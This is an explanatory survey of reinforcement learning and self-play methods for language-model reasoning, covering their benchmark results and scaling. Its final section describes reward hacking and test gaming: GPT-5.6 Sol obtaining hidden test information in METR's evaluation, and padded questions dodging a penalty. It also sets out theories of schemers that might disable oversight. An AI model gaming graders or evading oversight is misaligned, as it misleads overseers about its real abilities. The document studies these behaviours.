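Some systems combine the search with reinforcement learning on the problem at hand. Bhan and colleagues contrast their method, which leaves the model's weights fixed, with TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), which adapts them to the specific problem. In TTT-Discover, each scored program can change the model that writes the next one, so information from earlier attempts no longer has to fit into a prompt.

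Training for discovery needs an objective that favours the best result over the average one, so ordinary expected reward is a poor choice. Suppose one model always writes a packing that scores 2.63, and another scores 2.64 once in 100 attempts and otherwise fails with a score of 0. The first has an average reward of 2.63 and the second about 0.03, so GRPO would favour the first. But if 2.63 is the existing record, only the second can break it, with a 63% chance in 100 attempts. A model trained for discovery can therefore be useful even if it is so unreliable that it would be useless as a general-purpose model.

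When the model is trained during the search, a record result could come from what the weights learned or from what the database stored. To test whether the model itself has gained an ability, researchers could compare its final and starting versions over many attempts at the same problem, without the database of earlier programs. They would also need to test it on related problems, because it could have memorised the best program found so far.

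## Experiments on training data the model generates itself

TTT-Discover trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, but people still choose the problem and write the evaluator. In other methods, the model may also write the problems and the answer key, and grade its own solutions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, asking where each method gets its tasks and rewards. They warn that when the model supplies both, the tasks, answers and grades can adapt to one another while performance by independent measures stagnates or declines. How much the model can learn therefore depends largely on what still comes from outside it.

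### Human problems with known answers

Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. It applies rejection fine-tuning in rounds to a human-written set of problems. When the model fails a problem, STaR also gives it the correct answer as a hint. The model writes reasoning that leads to that answer, then trains on the reasoning with the hint removed.

In the Aimeville case, a model that never reaches 73 on its own might find a derivation if it is given the answer. This produces training text when ordinary sampling finds none. But checking the answer is then almost useless, because the model can write 73 at the end of a faulty argument.

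ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) dropped the hints and sampled many solutions per problem. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) note in *J-Zero* that the supply of human answers limits all such methods. That supply limits the problems available for training, but not necessarily what a model learns from them. In the rewrite-grammar experiment, a model trained with GRPO solved harder problems than any in its training set, whereas rejection fine-tuning levelled off.

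### Absolute Zero: a code executor and nothing else

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no problems written by people. As Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) describe it in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, one model acts as both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. An executor runs the program to get the output, so the answer key is right even if the model couldn't have worked out the answer itself. As the solver, the model has to supply whichever of the program, input or output is missing.

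For example, suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list:

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must write | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 4, 8] | The output | It equals 12 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 12 | An input | The program turns it into 12, so [5, 12] also passes |
| Induction | Some pairs, such as [3, 4, 8] → 12 and [1, 2] → 2 | A program | It gives the right outputs on other pairs |

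The other pairs matter in induction because a wrong program can fit both pairs in the table. For example, a program that adds up every number after the first fits both, but it turns [2, 5, 6] into 11 instead of 8.

Training can start from a single trivial example. The proposer receives earlier tasks for reference. A filter discards programs that fail to run, are unsafe or don't always give the same output for the same input.

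The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share r of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$R_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } r=0 \text{ or } r=1\\ 1-r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A task that the solver never solves earns 0, since it may be impossible. One that it solves half the time earns 0.5, and one that it always solves earns 0. On paper, the best task is one that the solver almost never solves, but a limited number of attempts changes this. If a task has a true success rate of p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

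$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, a task with a 1% success rate gives an average reward of 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail. The average reward is highest, at 0.65, for a task that the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran Absolute Zero on four base models and tested them on 11 benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The models' average scores rose by 3.5 to 8.9 points, although Absolute Zero had trained them only on code. Some of this gain may come from how the researchers tested the base models. With Qwen3-4B-Base, nearly a third of the total improvement was on GSM8K's school word problems, where the score rose from 72.6% to 89.3%, but Chu and colleagues measured the same base model at 87.0% without this training.

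### Absolute Zero over many attempts

Chae and colleagues compared 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models with their starting points, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, on two sets of programming exercises and on AIME. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts (small k), while the starting models did better with many (large k). Yue and colleagues found the same crossover with human-written problems, but in Chae and colleagues' comparison the trained models' loss at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that the changing supply of tasks helps preserve variety. They cite Liang and colleagues (2025), who had a model rewrite existing problems and reported gains in pass@k even at large k.

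Chae and colleagues conclude that the starting model's reasoning capacity limits that of the trained model. They argue this by adapting the support theorem from *The Invisible Leash*, but that theorem barely constrains a model that gives every output some probability. Their measurements support only the weaker conclusion that self-play did not visibly extend the model's reasoning capacity on these benchmarks. The programming exercises are short, so they probably leave little room for self-play to extend it.

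Tasks that Absolute Zero writes for itself might provide a better test. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction tasks from different points in training and gave the 7B models eight attempts at each. Later tasks were harder and drew longer responses. The trained model also varied its response length with difficulty more than the starting model did. A code executor can check any number of answers, so researchers could give the starting model thousands of attempts at the latest tasks and see which it still fails.

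Entropy still fell during self-play in both model sizes, as it commonly does in reinforcement learning, though it fell more slowly in a 3B run that trained only the solver. The proposer's outputs stayed more varied than the solver's. Training left about 46% of the 7B model's weights unchanged, fewer than ordinary RLVR did but more than supervised fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues compared published models with different training recipes, so self-play may not have caused that difference.

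### Answers by majority vote

A code executor can check a program, but it can't check the answer to a question written in ordinary language. In 2025, Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced R-Zero, which trains two copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the Solver for matching it. This is a form of sharpening, in which training makes the model's most common answer more likely, so it helps only where that answer is right.

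The Challenger's reward makes this harder because it is highest when half of the Solver's answers match the majority. Suppose the Solver answers nine times, and each answer is either correct or the same wrong number. If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, the majority is correct 99.9% of the time. That falls to 73% when the chance is 60%, and to 50% when the chance is 50%. The reward is therefore highest for questions whose answer keys are least reliable. The problem is smaller when the wrong answers differ from one another, since a correct answer with half of the votes would then win easily.

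Training on answer keys produced by voting improved performance, but only for a few rounds. Liu and colleagues cite R-Zero's own figures, in which the accuracy of these keys fell from 79% to 63% and performance declined after three or four rounds. In tests by Chu and colleagues, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 44.9% to 49.6%, and performance peaked in the second round.

The questions can also become less varied while appearing more varied. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how many different pairs of adjacent words R-Zero's questions contained, which fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then rose again. But the questions had also become much longer, and longer texts contain more word pairs even if their content is no more varied. Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking. R-Zero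 penalises questions that share too much wording with others in the batch, and padding may be an easy way to avoid the penalty.

The questions became harder, even when measured against answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the one being trained. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the length of the questions, but they don't compare questions of equal length.

### Grades from a judge

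Most writing tasks have no single answer to vote on, so the model's responses need to be graded instead. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write instructions as the Challenger and respond to them as the Solver. A reward model scored the responses, and the Challenger received a higher reward when the scores were lower. The training was "data-free" in that the developers supplied no prompts, but it used an external reward model trained on other people's preference data.

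A low score doesn't guarantee that a task is useful. After 1,000 training steps, the Challenger produced a request to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. In some runs, the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With an earlier reward model, the Solver answered most requests with Python code, which evidently scored well.

Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second reward for both roles. The original model graded each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and whether the response addressed most of it. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

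They tested the models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compared each response with one from the original model. A model no better than the original would win a third of the time, with the rest split between ties and losses. Self-play won 40.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% for GRPO on prompts from Alpaca, an existing instruction dataset. Continuing from the GRPO model, self-play raised the win rate to 43.1%, a gain of about 18 of the benchmark's 805 questions. Without the second reward, the win rate fell slightly to 40.0%.

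A fixed judge stops being useful once it can no longer tell the model's better responses from its worse ones. J-Zero therefore trains the judge as well. If the judge labelled its own training data, it would learn its own mistakes, so Chu and colleagues use pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the model produced it:

- They rank the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer questions.
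- They rank an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

Claude Opus 4.8 compared the responses to check these assumptions. It chose the Solver's answer 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It chose the assembled answer 70% to 80% of the time in later rounds but only 21% of the time in the first, so most labels of the second kind were wrong in that round.

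J-Zero nevertheless improved for all ten rounds the researchers ran. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, with the best round for each method.

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training the judge helped, especially with writing, but the fixed judge accounts for 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on writing. The judge began as an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had trained. R-Zero didn't have such a model, so part of J-Zero's lead comes from using a good outside judge. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet built a version in which one base model fills all three roles.

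### Adding documents

Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop fails because errors in questions and answers accumulate and because the proposer has no information that the solver lacks. In SPICE, the Challenger reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. The Reasoner, which is the same model, has to answer without the passage.

The table shows averages over the 11 benchmarks. In the fixed-Challenger column, a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, wrote the questions and wasn't trained. The OctoThinker models are Llama models with further mid-training.

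| Starting model | No training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed, larger Challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE has the best average every time, but for 19 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, its score equals the best of the other scores to one decimal place. So many ties are surprising, and the size of SPICE's lead needs independent confirmation.

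The documents' contribution is clearer from an experiment that left them out, in which Qwen3-4B-Base reached 40.7, compared with 43.9 with them. About 60% of the improvement over the untrained model therefore didn't depend on the documents. They also come from public web collections, so the base model may have seen many of them in pretraining.

Both roles improved during training. A Reasoner saved early in training answered 55% of questions from the Challenger saved at the same point, but only 35% of those from a later Challenger. A later Reasoner answered 85% of the early Challenger's questions. Harder questions don't always require more reasoning, though. In one printed example, the task is to find the distance between an alien planet and its star, given a moon that causes perfect eclipses. The intended solution uses proportions, but the correct option is the distance from the Earth to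 the Sun, which a model could recall.

Liu and colleagues also compared rewards for the Challenger. Their own reward depends on the variance of the Reasoner's results and is highest when the Reasoner succeeds half the time. The last column gives the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base after SPICE training with each reward. The R-Zero row leaves out R-Zero's repetition penalty.

| Reward | Solve rate 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Score |
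|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40.7 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 43.6 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 44.9 |

When Chae and colleagues put the R-Zero reward into Absolute Zero, however, accuracy fell by 2%. This may be because Absolute Zero uses an executor that guarantees a correct answer key, so even a very hard task is valid. In SPICE, the model extracts the answer itself, so a question that the Reasoner almost never gets right may have a wrong key.

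### Adding human examples

Yu and colleagues supplied a small amount of human data instead. Their method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 questions (about 2,300 or 11,600). The Challenger receives up to five of these each time it generates a question. The Solver trains on both human and generated questions, mostly of medium difficulty.

With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 49.9 to 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few using 1% of the human questions, and 56.7 with R-Few using 5%. A model trained on the full human set scored 56.0. With the 4B model, R-Few scored 50.7, while training on the full set gave 54.3. The Challenger's questions also stayed stable in length and variety, which suggests that the human examples steadied the Challenger. But the Solver also trained directly on the human questions, and Yu and colleagues don't report results for training on 11,600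 questions without self-play.

### Adding a search engine

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine over Wikipedia. The proposer starts from an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question. Since an unanswerable question would defeat every solver, the solver first has to answer from the documents that the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones. Only questions that pass this check go into training, where the solver has to search for itself.

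The unrelated documents keep the proposer from asking questions that have a clear answer only within the documents it found. For example, a proposer that found five biographies could otherwise ask who was born earliest, but nobody could answer that by searching all of Wikipedia.

Training both the proposer and the solver through self-play raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5% to 49.5%. Training only the solver raised it to 44.2%, and training only the proposer raised it to 41.7%. When only the solver trained, it soon answered about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions, and its scores on two of the benchmarks then began to fall.

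Removing the check eliminated nearly all of the improvement from self-play. The average on simpler questions was 48.2% before training, 60.0% after full self-play and 49.5% after self-play without the check. On questions that require several facts, the figures were 36.5%, 41.6% and 36.7%. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a valid answer key matters more than the quantity of generated tasks. The method still relies on human supervision, because Lu and colleagues took the starting answers from public training sets.

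Training data can also come from another system that plays against itself. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained neural networks to play board games, turned their searches for good moves into written reasoning, and trained language models on the text. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the new training data contained only games. This is distillation, so the language model's own errors don't affect the quality of the data. The examples that teach the model to choose a move end with that move in a box, so some of the gain may come from learning to box the final answer.

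### Model collapse

Training in a loop with no outside signal can also make a model lose information it had already learned. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described this effect as model collapse. When each model trains on text generated by the previous one, rare content disappears first. The cause is sampling noise, which can also reduce diversity in reinforcement learning.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs mention an unusual fact, and each new model exactly fits a sample of 100 outputs from its predecessor. The fact has a 37% chance of being missing from the first sample, in which case it never returns, and about an 84% chance of being lost within ten generations. If the original model's outputs included 30 such facts, about 25 would be lost. On average, the frequency of these facts doesn't change, because the few that survive become more common. Real networks generalise and never reach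 a probability of exactly zero, so they lose content more gradually. They also add errors, which the next generation learns.

Keeping the original data prevents the fact from disappearing from the training data. If one of 100 human-written texts contained the fact, and each generation trained on those texts plus 100 generated ones, at least 0.5% of the training texts would always contain it. Shumailov and colleagues found that a language model degraded much less when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

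Filtering answers with a verifier protects accuracy but not variety. Take the earlier example, with a wrong answer A at 0.7 and correct answers B and C at 0.2 and 0.1. If each generation copies a finite sample of the last, one answer eventually takes over, and there is a 70% chance that it is A. If a verifier removes A every time, the answer that takes over is always correct, but there is still only one, B with probability 2/3 or C with probability 1/3. Keeping variety requires old data or an objective that rewards variety. A majority vote protects neither accuracy nor variety, since it removes rare answers whether or not they are right.

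### Which outside signals have extended capability?

Of the training signals covered here, only exact answers to problems from outside the model have good evidence of extending what a model can do. That evidence comes from GRPO in the rewrite grammar, not from STaR or ReST-EM. It remains unproven that training with a code executor extends capability. Absolute Zero is the most promising of the self-play methods because it can generate valid tasks without limit, but the one test at large k (many attempts per problem) found no gain.

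Experiments that use majority votes, learned judges, documents, small sets of human examples or search engines mainly report single-attempt scores or win rates, which can't show whether training extended the range of problems the model can solve. Voting could still extend that range in principle, by making the steps of long problems more reliable. Testing this would require training on short questions, then comparing the trained and base models over many attempts at long questions with reliable answer keys.

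## Developers' reports: large reinforcement learning runs

Most of the experiments described so far trained models with at most 32 billion parameters. Developers have applied reinforcement learning to much larger models, with far more computation, and they report some of the largest gains. But their reports leave out much of what we need to tell where those gains came from.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

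DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) that they skipped this stage because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. The rewards for a correct answer and for the required format had equal weight.

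The average single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the original preprint gave a final score of 71.0%.) Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the trained model's score to 86.7%. The article gives no score for the base model over many attempts, and one can't be calculated from its single-attempt average. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts. If it always solved the same 15.6% of problems and never the others, more attempts wouldn't raise its score.

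Responses also grew steadily longer during training. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Part of the gain therefore depended on allowing longer responses. Comparing the two models at equal numbers of attempts would favour the trained one, because its longer responses use more computation per attempt.

### Was the reflection already there?

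Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches without being shown how. They describe an "aha moment" in training, when the word "wait" suddenly became more common in such reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dispute that this behaviour was new, because they found such self-reflection in samples from DeepSeek-V3 Base. They also argue that a common version of GRPO lengthens wrong answers, because it divides each response's loss by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens. The objective printed in the *Nature* article does not divide by length, so this effect may not explain R1-Zero's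 longer responses.

The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning made an existing habit more common and probably more useful. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions and a reliable verifier can bring out. But a base model may write "wait" without being able to use it well. In the token-replacement experiments, accuracy fell when researchers inserted the word by a fixed rule.

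DeepSeek's results for R1, the later model, show that imitation can also teach this style quickly. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, an early version scored 59.0% on AIME, closing about 70% of the gap between the base model and R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%. A few thousand examples could hardly teach the model much new mathematics, but they could teach it a way of working that makes better use of what it already represents.

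### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small trusted program checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that takes the current state of a proof and suggests tactics, which are commands that advance it. The network also estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs to choose which lines of argument to pursue. Lean rejects any invalid step, so it would have rejected the Aimeville rollout, whose two errors cancelled out.

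Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so training favours short proofs. If a proof splits into two parts that need three and seven more tactics, the score from that point is −7, because only the longer branch counts. This rewards splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

People have written far too few problems in Lean for training at this scale. The developers therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each problem, for a total of about 80 million formal statements. The translator was often wrong, and on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time. But a wrong translation can still be a valid exercise. If "every positive integer" becomes "every integer", the new statement may be false, and AlphaProof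 can learn by disproving it. AlphaProof prioritized new problems and those it solved only some of the time.

AlphaProof's weight updates are closer to rejection fine-tuning than to GRPO. The system discards failed attempts and trains the network by next-token prediction on the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs. In the rewrite-grammar experiment, rejection fine-tuning levelled off, possibly because successful rollouts contained invalid steps. AlphaProof avoids that problem because Lean checks every step, and its tree search can find proofs that the network would rarely write on its own.

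For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets that the developers kept out of training. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

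| Method | Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam undergraduate competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Test-time training used up to 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search, so the table doesn't show how much the training itself contributed. Increasing the search time 360-fold added 10.5 points on the IMO problems. If search kept improving at the same rate per doubling, another 1,000-fold increase would bring its score to about 56%, close to the 58.3% with training. Search may well level off sooner, but finding out would require a longer search.

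At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each of the three problems took two to three days of test-time training. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini proposed candidate answers where a problem asked for one. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

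Hubert and colleagues also compare versions of AlphaProof saved at different points in training. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search, and they report that earlier versions couldn't match this even with vastly more search. This comparison is more informative about capability extension because the weaker model gets the larger search budget, and it provides the best evidence of capability extension in these developers' reports. Some of the improvement may be in writing Lean, though, since the network had trained on only about 300,000 human-written proof steps before reinforcement learning. The network also estimates how many proof steps remain, and a better estimate makes each step of search more effective.

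### How gains grow with computation

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise during reinforcement learning. They fit the average single-attempt success rate R after an amount of computation C with

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 0.21, A is 0.61, B is 2 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The score reaches 0.41 after 2,000 hours, 0.53 after 4,000, 0.59 after 8,000 and 0.60 after 16,000.

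In their longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted performance over the next 50,000. They measured performance on 1,000 held-out problems from the same source as the training set, so the curve doesn't directly predict results on other tasks.

The ceiling A depends on the training recipe as well as the base model. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer responses and larger batches also raised it. A plateau may therefore reflect the recipe rather than the limit of what the base model can do. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the computation.

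Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and compared the saturating curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. By step 350, the model trained on mathematics had stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code had levelled off. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report of straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model. A straight line can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

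Neither curve measures what a model can solve over many attempts. When Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts, reinforcement learning usually lowered the share of mathematics problems solved, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved from 34.0% to 51.0%. Both models had the same number of attempts, so the increase suggests broader coverage but is not a strict test of whether training extended the model's capabilities.

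They also used a language model to classify the strategies in 3,840 responses from the trained model. About 13% used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. But 16 is a small sample, so a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time.

### How much a reward can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the computation it uses. He estimates that each token still gives the model about three bits of information late in pretraining. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per rollout, and a rollout can take 10,000 tokens, or a million for long tasks.

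By this estimate, fewer than two million tokens of pretraining supply as much information as the correctness checks could have supplied in all of R1-Zero's training. But nobody would expect two million tokens of web text to raise an AIME score by 62 points. Ord acknowledges that some information is worth much more than other information, and that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. He mainly predicts that reinforcement learning will produce deep but narrow skills. Cheng and colleagues' results give this some support. Training on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics, but its effects on other subjects varied, and the same data often improved either Qwen or Gemma and made the other worse.

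In a separate essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation at inference, when the model is answering. He bases this mainly on OpenAI's published charts for its o1 model, which show the AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference computation and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more training computation.

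Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the computation axis. It adds that better algorithms can make the curve much steeper, citing Khatri and colleagues' recipe, which had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. The 10,000-fold figure therefore deserves little weight.

Epoch AI also claims that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of computation at inference, which would be capability extension. The claim is plausible for long tasks with many steps, where small gains in reliability per step add up, but the article offers no measurements of base models to support it.

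### Benchmark records and new theorems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems maintained by Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can't plausibly explain most of such a large rise.

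A correct proof of a new theorem would show that the whole system can produce new mathematics, but not that reinforcement learning gave the model that ability. The ability could also have come from a stronger base model, better data, new tools or a longer search. A list of successes is hard to interpret unless the developer reports how many problems it attempted and how much computation it used on each.

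### A comparison that would settle it

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would need to test a base model and its reward-trained version with the same tools, search procedure and token limit. The problems should be newer than the pretraining data to rule out leaked answers, and a proof checker should verify the solutions to rule out lucky guesses. The base model's prompt should include a few worked examples so that the model doesn't fail just because of the format.

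A test could give the trained model ten attempts per problem and the base model 100,000. If the base model failed every time, its success rate on that problem would be below about one in 33,000, at 95% confidence. With 50 problems, the base model would need five million attempts, slightly fewer than the 5.3 million rollouts in R1-Zero's training, so a large developer could run the test. Including a third model that used the same amount of extra computation for next-token training on worked solutions would show whether the gain required a reward.

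## Observation: what reward-trained models pursue

A success rate measures what a trained model can do, but not whether it pursues the task or the score. These two goals lead to different behavior only when the scorer makes mistakes. In 2026, researchers and developers reported several cases in which models tried to satisfy a scorer without doing the task.

### Three accounts of what reward does

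Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as a signal that makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations. In one example, a developer presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. This strengthens the AI's routines for recognising and picking up trash, but doesn't give it a reason to press the button, because thoughts about the button never led to reward. Turner therefore expects trained systems to pursue things that went along with reward in training, and to care about reward itself only secondarily, if at all. Some argue that systems will seek reward because training selects for it. Turner thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people care mostly about genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it.

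Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects in the comments that a system that understands its situation well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the reward-seeking policy, unless reward matches task completion perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replies that other features of training, such as regularisation, can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

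The pressure Christiano describes is strongest on hard tasks. If none of eight GRPO rollouts solves a programming task, but one passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests, training on that task reinforces only the exploit. A KL penalty wouldn't help much, because the KL-penalised optimum keeps the base model's ratio of exploits to solutions.

Turner also noted that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has learned from text that describes reward, graders and cheating, so reward can reinforce ideas about reward from the first step.

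*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, offers a second account, in which a language model learns from its pretraining text to simulate characters who might have produced the text so far. On this view, whether a model cheats depends on which character its training and the prompt suggest. Its behaviour should therefore vary with how the prompt frames the task, and training on one kind of misconduct may bring out others that the same character would commit. The main difficulty is that reinforcement learning selects outputs by their score, whether or not they suit any character in the pretraining text. After enough of it, what scored well may explain the model's behaviour better than any character does.

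Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a third account, the behavioural selection model, in December 2025. It asks which "cognitive patterns" produce actions that lead training to keep those same patterns. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three candidates:

- Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake.
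- Schemers pursue influence in deployment as a means to power, which they can use for almost any long-term goal.
- Kludges pursue a collection of narrower aims that paid off in training, such as hard-coding the expected test results or flattering the user.

At their best, all three behave identically in training, and all three would cheat whenever cheating is rewarded. In deployment, a schemer might try to disable oversight, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue any strategy very different from those that worked in training. The model is therefore better at predicting which behavior training selects than why the trained system behaves that way. According to the post, the model also leaves out reflection and deliberation, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations".

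The three accounts make different predictions about the earlier example, in which the visible Aimeville answer key misprints 73 as 72. Turner would expect a model trained on accurate keys to box 73. On the simulator view, the answer depends on whether the rest of the prompt suggests a careful mathematician or a student gaming an exam. The selection model predicts 72 if training often included visible wrong keys, and makes no firm prediction if it didn't.

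### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

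| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Counting cheats as failures treats the model as unable to do tasks that it might have done honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and discarding them leaves no data for several informative long tasks. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not far more capable than its competitors.

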